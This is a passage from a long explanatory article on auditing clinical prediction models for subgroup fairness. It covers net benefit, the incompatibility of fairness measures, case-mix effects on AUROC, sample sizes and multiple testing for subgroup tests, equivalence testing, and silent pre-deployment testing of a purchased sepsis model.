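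Net benefit puts correct and false alerts on one scale. Clinicians first choose the threshold *t*, the risk at which acting is only just worthwhile. The formula is then:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ number of patients

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. With a threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumors for each one on a cancer, so the harm of a false positive is weighted at one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

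All six comparisons treat the recorded outcome as true, so a biased outcome label can distort any of them. If the label is in doubt, Matos and colleagues suggest instead comparing how often the model flags patients from each group who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, but the condition affects 10% of group A and 2% of group B.

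| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The error rates are identical, but six out of seven alerts in group B are false. If a score is equally strong evidence of illness in both groups, one that indicates a 30% risk in group A indicates only about a 7% risk in group B.

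The hospital could equalise positive predictive values by raising group B's threshold until 47% of that group's alerts were correct. But if the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity would then be very unequal between the groups, because the model would catch only about 41% of group B's ill patients instead of 80%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that links these measures, where *p* is the prevalence (the share of the group with the condition) and PPV is the positive predictive value:

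false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ unless the model raises no false alarms. In the example, for group B to match group A's PPV at the same sensitivity, its false-positive rate would have to be 1.8% instead of 10%, which would take a much better model.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The company that sold it replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39%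 for White defendants in the data.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of ill patients is the same in both groups, and the average score of healthy patients is the same in both groups. A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal prevalence or its predictions are perfect.

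If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so the average must be 10% in group A and 2% in group B. Suppose ill patients average 50% in both groups. Healthy patients must then average 5.6% in group A and 1.0% in group B. Healthy patients in group A therefore score, on average, more than five times as high as those in group B, and this ratio is the same for any shared average below 100% among ill patients.

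Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict is therefore mild when the groups have similar prevalence. If the condition affected 9% of group B instead of 2%, the positive predictive values would be 47% in group A and 44% in group B, a difference that would worry few hospitals.

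### When the patients cause the gap

A model's AUROC can differ across age groups even when its risk estimates are correct in every group. Suppose a model sorts patients into three risk levels, and the risk it gives for each level is exactly correct for patients of any age.

| Predicted and actual risk of death | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 500 |
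| 40% | 100 | 400 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The model gives a younger and an older patient with the same risk the same score. The AUROC is lower in the older group because most patients in that group are fairly sick. A patient who dies and one who survives are therefore more likely to have similar risks, and no model could reliably distinguish them.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups. This was true for every kind of group difference the study covered, including differences in characteristics, in how common the disease is and in how it presents.

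#### An audit of an intensive-care model

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict death within 30 days. The paper also reports an audit of the model on 9,806 patients at a Boston hospital.

| Group | Patients | Died | AUROC | Average predicted risk minus death rate |
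|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.95 | +0.4 points |
| Aged 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 points |
| White | 6,465 | 9.4% | 0.89 | +0.4 points |
| Black | 895 | 7.7% | 0.91 | +2.4 points |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 16.7% | 0.91 | −3.0 points |

The model had its lowest AUROC in the oldest patients, although their average predicted risk was almost exactly right. Its calibration was worst in Black patients and those of other or unknown race, whose AUROCs were slightly higher than White patients'. An auditor who used only one measure would have missed one of these findings.

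The low AUROC among patients aged 80 and over may be a case-mix effect, since nearly all patients of that age in intensive care are very ill. Ismukhamedova and colleagues did not test this. The calibration gap of 0.024 in Black patients is harder to dismiss. The model predicted that about 10.1% would die and 7.7% did, so it overstated their risk by nearly a third, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only about 70 deaths. If a high score brings closer monitoring, the error gives Black patients extra attention, but if a high score prompts doctors to discuss limiting treatment, it could lead to avoidable deaths.

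Average calibration can hide large errors in patients with high predicted risk. When the researchers ran a version of the model on patients from Stanford, it overstated risk by 1.6 points on average but by 16.7 points in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions. These patients would trigger alerts, so a hospital should compare predicted and observed risk at several risk levels in each subgroup.

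#### A minority with the higher AUROC

Case mix can also make a model look better in a disadvantaged group. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids months later. Its AUROC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the data.

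The Black patients varied more in pain, other illness and neighborhood poverty, so their risks were more spread out and easier to rank. When the researchers compared them only with similar White patients, the White AUROC rose to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on how many White patients they matched to each Black patient. The remaining gap of 0.04 to 0.05 was no longer statistically significant, but matching had discarded most of the White patients, which makes any gap harder to confirm. Case mix therefore explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

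A high AUROC in a minority group therefore gives little reassurance. Ladhania and colleagues argue that patients would be better off in a group with uniformly low risk and a low AUROC than in one where some members are at very high risk.

#### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

The reverse also happens. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted. Its AUROC was 0.81 both for patients aged 65 and over and for younger patients, but 56% of the older patients were admitted, compared with 31% of the younger. Both groups had the same threshold, a predicted risk of 35%.

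If predicted risks are accurate and scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with these figures would catch about 91% of admissions among the older patients, with a specificity of about 47%, and 69% among the younger, with a specificity of about 78%. The older patients' average risk, 56%, is well above the threshold, so the model flags most of them. The younger patients' average is just below it, so the model flags only those whose records suggest a higher risk than is usual for their group. Whether this difference is a fault depends on how the hospital uses the model. For planning beds, one threshold for everyone is sensible. If the alert also led staff to start treatment sooner, younger patients who needed a bed would be more likely than older ones to miss that earlier treatment.

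### Separating case mix from bias

A hospital can estimate how much of a gap comes from case mix by reweighting one group to resemble the other. In the example with three levels of risk, the analyst would count each younger patient at 1% risk as one-seventh of a patient, each one at 10% as two and a half patients, and each one at 40% as four. The younger group then has the same mix of risks as the older group, and its AUROC falls from 0.87 to the older group's 0.74, so case mix explains the whole gap. If the older group's AUROC had been 0.68, a gap of 0.06 would remain for the hospital to investigate.

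Real patients differ in many ways at once, so Pfohl and colleagues calculate the weights with a statistical model:

1. Choose the characteristics to hold equal, such as the main diagnosis, other illnesses and severity on arrival.
2. For each patient in the whole population, estimate the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the subgroup.
3. Use that probability as the patient's weight, so that patients who resemble the subgroup count for more.
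4. Recalculate the AUROC, sensitivity or other measure with the weights, and compare it with the subgroup's own figure.

The choice in step 1 determines what a remaining gap means. Comparing patients with the same model score tests calibration, which is whether that score carries the same risk in both groups. If the analyst instead compares patients with the same characteristics, a remaining gap suggests that the outcome depends on something else that differs between the groups. That could be an unrecorded illness, worse access to care or a label that means different things in each group.

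Matching or reweighting does not always close a gap. Ladhania and colleagues cite a study of kidney injury models in which matching did not reduce the difference between men and women. Both methods also need groups that overlap. Few 30-year-olds resemble a frail 88-year-old, and if the analyst gives those few very large weights, the result depends mostly on them.

The most important limitation of reweighting is that it can make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a model performs poorly in everyone with kidney disease, which is more common in old age. Once the analyst reweights the younger group to match the older group's rate of kidney disease, the performance gap between them disappears. This shows that age is not the cause, but the model might still have served both groups better if the vendor had trained it on more kidney patients. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate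 errors caused by poor fit from errors that even the best model would make. To separate them, a hospital needs to run a second model on the same patients.

### Which measure should decide

The case for equal error rates is based on how errors affect patients. A model can miss sepsis more often in one ethnic group than in others, even if its alerts are equally reliable in every group. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) note in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* that a miss can delay treatment, while a false alarm causes anxiety and needless tests. They therefore want developers to report the two kinds of error separately for each group, at the threshold that clinicians will use.

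A hospital usually needs a separate risk threshold for each group to make error rates equal, so two patients with the same 15% risk could receive different care because of their ethnicity. Hospitals can also close a gap in error rates by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody.

Supporters of calibration answer that a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, clinicians have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently depending on their group. A calibrated score lets the hospital use one threshold for everyone. But a calibrated model can still fail to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. If 2% of group B had the condition, a model that gave every patient in the group a risk of 2% would be calibrated for that group but couldn't identify which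 patients had it.

Net benefit detects both failures. In the example with groups A and B, suppose clinicians would accept at most four false alarms for each correct one, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. Per 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 80 − 90/4 = 57.5 in group A and 16 − 98/4 = −8.5 in group B. The model therefore does net harm in group B, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in group A, where it is beneficial. The useless calibrated model would have a net benefit of zero.

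Net benefit is not suitable for a direct comparison of groups, however, because it is naturally lower where a condition is rare. It is also zero in every group if nobody receives treatment, although that policy hurts most where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that includes the burden of disease:

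subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. They tested the measure on models that predict type 2 diabetes in 477,558 British volunteers, assuming that a lifestyle programme prevents 58% of cases. Without a model, the score was 9,801 per 10,000 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants, whose risk was much higher. A model that used ethnicity as an input raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435. Both groups benefited, but Asian participants gained far more, which narrowed the gap. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but it left both groups worse off.

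When capacity is limited, choosing which groups to prioritize is a judgment that no formula can make. In a second example, the researchers had only enough lung scans for 3% of people. Favoring the most deprived fifth of the population raised that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by at most 0.8 per 10,000. Many health services would accept that trade.

The main objection to net benefit is that clinicians must agree on a threshold. For ADNEX, doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues address this by plotting net benefit across the whole plausible range, and recommend reporting it alongside AUROC and a calibration plot. Another objection is that people could use a positive net benefit in every group to excuse large inequalities. Matos and colleagues prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group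 to requiring strict equality, but warn that the groups that benefit least may be the first to lose out as a model ages.

For a hospital deciding whether to use a purchased model, the strongest case is for comparing net benefit between subgroups. Calibration shows whether one threshold will suit all of them. Sensitivity also needs a minimum wherever staff might take the absence of an alert as reassurance, because net benefit assumes that a missed patient is no worse off than without the model. That assumption is false if a nurse who would have called a doctor waits because the screen shows no warning.

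## How many local patients a subgroup test needs

An overall sensitivity sets a floor, often a very low one, under the sensitivity in any subgroup. Among *N* ill patients, a model with an overall sensitivity *S* misses (1 − *S*) × *N*, and a group with a share *x* of the ill patients contains *x* × *N* of them. If every miss falls in that group, *N* cancels, which gives the worst case that Walston and colleagues calculated:

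lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

If the model misses more patients than the group contains, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

In the radiology studies that the researchers collected, the average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients on average. With those figures, the formula allows a sensitivity as low as 66% in women, so sensitivity can be well below the overall figure even in a group that makes up about half of patients. The researchers used each group's share of all patients, but the formula should use its share of patients who have the disease. If Asian patients are 14% of all patients and get the disease half as often as everyone else, they are only about 7.5% of those who have it. With an overall sensitivity of 90%, the lowest possible sensitivity in Asian patients then falls from 29% to zero.

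A hospital can also use the formula in reverse, to find how large a group must be for the overall sensitivity to guarantee a minimum within it. An overall sensitivity of 90% guarantees at least 70% only in groups that contain a third or more of the ill patients, and few of the groups hospitals worry about are that large. For smaller groups, someone has to count how many of the ill patients the tool detects and how many it misses.

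### Telling two groups apart

The supplement to the review by Walston and colleagues gives a formula for the number of ill patients needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities that the test should be able to tell apart, and *p* is the value halfway between them.
- 1.96 limits false findings. If the groups are really equal, the test will report a difference 5% of the time.
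- 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, at 80%. One real gap in five will still go unnoticed.
- The square roots measure how far chance moves the results, first if the groups are equal and then if they differ.

Dividing *n* by the prevalence gives the number of patients, ill and healthy, that each group must contain.

The worked example is software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To tell a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.418)² / 0.10² = 1.399 / 0.01, or about 140 patients with tuberculosis in each group. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means 1,399 patients of each sex. The study checked in the example had 1,232 patients in total, of whom 132 had tuberculosis, fewer than one sex alone would need. By this test, 67% of the datasets in the tuberculosis studies were at risk of being too small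 to compare men with women, according to Osaka Metropolitan University. Ethnic groups are usually much smaller than either sex, so a dataset large enough to compare men with women may still be too small to compare ethnic groups.

Walston and colleagues call this the Wilson confidence interval formula, but it is the usual formula for comparing two proportions. (The Wilson interval is a range around a single proportion.) The 140 patients are enough to detect a ten-point gap. A hospital that copies the method could wrongly conclude that they are enough for a five-point gap, because of the formula's name and because the supplement describes the calculation as having a half-width of 5%. Detecting a five-point gap, between 92.5% and 87.5%, takes about 564 ill patients in each group.

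A hospital that only wants to know one group's sensitivity can aim for a narrow interval instead. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% interval no more than ten points wide. The number of ill patients is then *S*(1 − *S*) ÷ 0.0255², where 0.0255 is the ten-point width divided by 2 × 1.96. The two approaches give nearly the same numbers:

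| Sensitivity is around | Ill patients for a ten-point interval | Ill patients per group to detect a ten-point gap | All patients per group for that gap, if 3% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 140 | 4,700 |
| 80% | 246 | 250 | 8,300 |
| 60% | 369 | 376 | 12,500 |

A subgroup test needs more patients for the same precision when the model misses many cases, because random variation in a proportion is largest near one half. The bottom row of the table applies to sepsis models, which often have a sensitivity of around 60%.

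Many researchers use a simpler rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept it as a starting point but warn that it ignores the model and the setting. With 100 ill patients and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%.

Testing calibration usually takes more patients than testing sensitivity or AUROC. For a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19, Riley and colleagues calculated that estimating AUROC precisely would take 347 patients, while estimating the calibration slope precisely (a check on whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough) would take 949. They also simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from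 about 60% to 100% by chance. A hospital that plots predicted against observed risk in a subgroup of 100 could easily mistake chance variation for a fault in the model.

### What thirty cases can show

A hospital that admits 20,000 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, has 600 sepsis cases a year. If Black patients account for 5% of those cases, there are 30. If the model detects 24 of them, its sensitivity in Black patients is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%.

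That interval is the Wilson interval. It keeps every true sensitivity for which 24 out of 30 would be an unremarkable result. With *s* as the measured sensitivity, *n* as the number of ill patients and *z* = 1.96, its ends are:

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The textbook interval is simpler, 80% plus or minus 14 points, or 66% to 94%. Whittle and colleagues warn that it is unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0 or 100%. The worst case is when the model misses nobody in a group. With 30 out of 30, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval starts at 89%. If the model misses none of *n* patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 10% here.

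Now suppose the model caught 485 of the other 570 cases, or 85%. The comparison has more power than one with 30 patients on each side, because the larger group's sensitivity is known fairly precisely. Even so, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. If the true sensitivity in Black patients were 70%, the test would miss the 15-point gap about four times in ten.

False alarms are easier to measure because most admissions don't involve sepsis. If Black patients are also 5% of the 19,400 admissions without sepsis, there are 970 of them, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within two percentage points. One year of records is therefore enough to estimate the false-alarm rate for this group, but gives only a very rough estimate of the share of sepsis cases missed.

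### Finding more cases

The hospital can find more cases by using older records. To detect a difference between 85% and 75%, it would need about 121 cases in Black patients, or four years of records, alongside its much larger comparison group. This is easy if the software can rescore old admissions. But if the vendor updated the model in that time, the hospital can't simply pool the stored scores, because they come from different versions. Changes in laboratory tests or in how staff code sepsis cause the same problem, and an average over several years can hide a recent decline in the model's performance.

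Hospitals that use the same product can also combine their results without sharing patient records. Each needs to send only the number of cases and the number caught in each group. If eight hospitals each have 30 cases and together catch 192 of 240, the interval shrinks to between 74% and 85%. This is reliable only if the tool works similarly at each hospital. In the four-system study of Epic's sepsis model, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so adding up alerts at one shared threshold would have mixed very different tests. Even if sensitivity is 80% across the eight hospitals, it could be 60% at one of them.

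*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise for organisations that have bought the same model. Each buyer shares its average result, number of patients and a measure of variation for every group. The method then pulls each buyer's figures towards the pattern across all buyers, most strongly where that buyer has few patients. In a test on census data, with 50 US states and territories as the buyers, the typical error of the group estimates fell by half, and the estimates improved in all but two places. Sharing helped even with one other buyer. The model in that test predicted income, and the other test of sharing used speech recognition, so hospitals may not see the same gain, though the statistical problem is much the same.

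### Combined groups

Some failures may affect only people who share several traits, such as older Black patients with kidney disease. If half of the 30 Black patients with sepsis are over 70 and a quarter have kidney disease, about four would be over 70 with kidney disease, assuming the two are independent. Kidney disease is more common in old age, so the real number would be somewhat higher, but still too small for a useful test.

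Even a large dataset can have very few patients in some subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used data on 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Analysts usually drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides any problem specific to them.

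**Partial pooling** keeps small groups in the analysis. In its simplest form, it estimates a group's result as a weighted average of the group's own result and the average for everyone, with more weight on the group's own result as the group gets larger. Suppose the average sensitivity is 85% and the true sensitivities of groups typically vary by about five points around it. For the 30 Black patients, the measured 80% gets a weight of 37%, and the pooled estimate is 83%. If the model caught two of the patients in the group of four, their measured 50% gets a weight of only 7%, and the pooled estimate is 82%.

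That is a sensible guess if the model is ordinary, since two misses in four patients is weak evidence. But if the model really does miss half of these patients, the method hides this. Khodak and colleagues say that such estimates are biased towards showing less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is.

Herlihy and colleagues reduce this danger by pulling the estimate for each small group towards a better target than the overall average. Their regression estimates the separate effects of age, sex and ethnicity on performance, then adds a term for each exact combination, which shrinks to zero unless the data support it. If sensitivity were four points lower in patients over 70, five points lower in Black patients and eight points lower in patients with kidney disease, the model would predict about 68% in people with all three traits, even with no such patients in the data. The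 hospital can also test whether combined groups do worse than their separate traits predict, by checking whether adding the combination terms improves the fit.

On the diabetes data, this gave much more accurate estimates for small groups than simple counting, but the intervals were at most 20% narrower. Borrowing information improves an estimate without making it much more certain, so claims of much narrower intervals deserve suspicion. *Model-based metrics* (2021), an earlier approach that models the scores using the whole sample, produced the narrowest intervals in Herlihy and colleagues' comparison, but those intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

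### Many groups, many false findings

If a model performs equally well in every group, a hospital that runs ten independent subgroup tests, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, has a 40% chance of at least one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, checked an audit method on artificial patients with 16 diseases, divided in 15 ways, which makes 240 comparisons. Without correction for multiple testing, about 12 would look significant even if no gap existed.

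The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten groups, a result counts only if its *p*-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the groups were equal) is below 0.005. In the tuberculosis example, this would raise the requirement from 140 ill patients per group to 238. Roy and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the four smallest of ten *p*-values were 0.003, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030 and the rest were above 0.05, this method would accept three results and the strict correction would accept one.

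The simplest protection is to run fewer tests. Before looking at any results, a hospital can write down which groups it will compare and on which measure, choosing groups that the vendor's data or the illness itself gives it some reason to worry about. But it will miss differences in groups it didn't think to compare. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) instead uses a program that repeatedly splits the patients wherever a model's performance differs most. On six models that predict death after a heart attack, the program picked out age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure again and again. Most hospitals would have listed age and sex, but perhaps not the other two. Because the program tries so many splits, the hospital should confirm any differences it finds on patients whose data the program did not use.

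Correcting for multiple tests makes each test stricter, so it misses more real gaps. A false lead takes an analyst some days to check, whereas a missed gap may harm patients for years. It seems reasonable to use the corrected results for firm conclusions and keep the uncorrected ones as a list of things to check. Enock (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, takes a similar view of results from a method for finding groups in which clinical models disagree. The strongest adequately powered result concerned the broad group of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, and results for smaller combinations were less certain. Enock treats such findings as reasons to investigate, and wants audits to report their power and their correction for multiple tests along with the estimates.

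Significance is also a poor guide to which gap is worst, because it depends partly on group size. In the artificial data, the size of the gap for each way of dividing patients had a rank correlation of 0.56 with how often the test found it significant. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by the smallest one the test could have detected.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

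In the sepsis example, comparing 24 of 30 with 485 of 570 gives a *p*-value of about 0.45, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 23 points worse for Black patients to 6 points better. That interval includes a large disparity, but a vendor or a busy committee might still report that sensitivity did not differ by ethnicity. As Roy and colleagues point out, a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the result looks the same in all three cases.

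To show that two groups are equal enough, a hospital has to reverse the test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the standard method, two one-sided tests:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in one direction.
3. Test the same in the other direction.
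4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level. With a margin of ten points, the hospital's interval runs from about 20 points worse to 5 points better, so it has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the true sensitivities were both 85%, the hospital would need about 115 cases in Black patients for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within ten points, and about 460 for five points. A hospital that only wants to check whether the tool does worse in the group can drop one of the two tests and needs about 83 cases for the ten-point margin.

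Anterior, which sells software for prior authorization, has published a test of this kind on its own product. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, using a margin of five percentage points. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference was well inside the margin. Only 920 cases had usable information on race. In these, the error rate was 6.7% for non-White and 7.3% for White patients (*p* = 0.80), and the interval (−4.8 to +3.7 points) was just inside the margin. The company still called the result for race inconclusive, because the test had a power of only 0.51 and the interval extended beyond the margin after adjustment for the insurers' guidelines.

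That was the right decision, and more candid than most vendors' statements about subgroups. The five-point margin is open to criticism, though, because when about 7% of decisions are wrong, it would allow 12% in another group. Tomek and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing a margin, but they suggest asking, among other questions, what result would change clinical practice. For a sepsis alert, the clinicians who rely on it should answer that question before anyone has seen the figures.

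Someone also has to decide what to do when the data are inconclusive, as they will be most of the time for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts presuming a model fair until the data show otherwise with presuming it unfair until the data show it is fair. Under the first presumption, a vendor can benefit from testing fewer patients from a minority, because it is then less likely to find a gap. The second gives the vendor a reason to collect more data, but applied strictly it would bar nearly every product from use on the smallest groups, including products that would help them. A hospital could reasonably require the vendor to show that the model is fair for groups large enough to test, and record the result for other groups as unknown, along with the number of cases.

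## Testing a purchased model before clinicians see its output

A hospital can find many of these failures before a model affects anyone's care if it tests in a sensible order. For example, in 2024 Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system centered on Boston, ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues published the results in April 2026.

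### Before the hospital signs

The hospital should first write down what staff will do when an alert appears and which mistake would hurt patients most. For example, a false alarm from a sepsis score matters much less if the score reorders a list that a specialist nurse reviews from an office than if it interrupts a ward nurse. These decisions determine which measure to compare between subgroups. They also suggest which subgroups to worry about, which for sepsis probably include people with kidney disease, people on chemotherapy and the very old.

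Questions to the vendor can then expose a model that doesn't suit this use or these patients. In September 2025 the main US hospital accreditor and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, issued advice on this in Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They want hospitals to ask how the vendor validated the tool, how it looked for bias and in which populations, and whether it will tune or test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. A vendor could answer all of that with generalities, so it helps to be more specific:

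| Question for the vendor | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| How many training patients were in each age band, sex, ethnic group and country, and how many of them had the condition? | Groups that were nearly absent from the training data |
| Which kinds of hospital supplied the records, and in which years? | A model from community hospitals on its way to a referral center |
| What outcome did the model learn to predict, and which staff actions does that outcome depend on? | A label that misjudges some groups, such as cost |
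| Which inputs exist only because a clinician already suspected the illness? | Alerts that follow the doctor instead of warning her |
| What does the model do when a result is missing? | Scores that are too low for patients who get fewer tests |
| Which patients did you leave out of training and testing? | No evidence on children, dialysis patients or people in palliative care |
| How many ill patients did you test in each group, and how many did the model catch? | Claims of equal performance that rest on a handful of cases |
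| What have you changed since that test? | Figures that belong to an older version |

Asking how a model handles missing results can turn up surprising details. The model at Mass General Brigham takes a blank oxygen field to mean the patient is breathing room air, so if a nurse forgets to chart the oxygen a patient is receiving, the patient will look healthier than she is.

Good answers still describe the vendor's patients, and to test its own the hospital needs access to the scores. It has the most bargaining power before it signs. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to settle during contracting who will monitor the tool, to set up a channel for news of updates, and to consider claiming rights over the model's outputs and local performance data. A hospital that intends to test properly should ask for the right to:

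- run the model on past records, and then silently on live patients, before it commits to the purchase;
- export every score with its time and the model's version number;
- publish the results and share counts with other hospitals;
- receive notice of each update early enough to repeat the test;
- leave without penalty if the model fails a standard that the hospital wrote down beforehand.

Hospitals can do all of this without the vendor revealing its formula. Because the source attributes rule is ending, American hospitals should also write the training-data questions into the contract.

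### Past records, then live patients

Running the model on past records is the quickest way to learn how it performs on the hospital's own patients. An analyst can score several years of admissions at once, which may yield enough cases to assess the smaller subgroups, and can estimate how many alerts each threshold would produce.

Past records can make information appear available earlier than it was. If a nurse draws a blood sample at 2 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 2.50, but the archive files it under 2 a.m., the test gives the model the result 50 minutes before it would have been available on the ward. A diagnosis that a coder added after discharge can cause the same problem, because the archive may show it as if doctors had known it on admission.

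**Silent running** removes this advantage by scoring live patients as they come in and storing the scores where clinicians can't see them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that such data reflect the true case mix, the variation in how staff acquire images, and the workflow, which past data may not capture. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds practical checks, including delays, missing inputs, and how often a patient is of a kind the model can't handle.

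Mass General Brigham matched Epic's inputs to its own data fields, refitted the model on about 250,000 adult visits from the first five months of 2023, and then stored a score every 15 minutes from 17 March to 31 August 2024. Nobody changed the model during the test, and its weekly accuracy showed no drift. Its AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. The test did not include a winter, when influenza fills emergency departments with feverish patients, most of whom don't have sepsis. A hospital that tests in spring and summer and launches in the fall should expect the number of alerts to change.

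Hiding the scores raises an ethical question, because the software may flag a patient who then dies without anyone having seen the alert. The usual defense is that patients get the same care as before and that nobody yet knows whether the alerts would help. That was reasonable at Mass General Brigham, where the review board judged the risk minimal and waived consent. The defense weakens as evidence grows that the model works, so a silent run should have an end date.

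Published silent tests vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* gathered 75 of them from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting one. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what happened clinically to the patients.

### Deciding who counts as a case

Most researchers choose one definition of the outcome, and that choice can greatly affect the result. Dutta and colleagues scored the same visits against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the research definition, which they had also used to refit the model; SEP-1, the government's definition for reporting the quality of hospital care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, the stricter surveillance definition.

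| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The last two columns appear to use the best-balanced threshold for each definition.)

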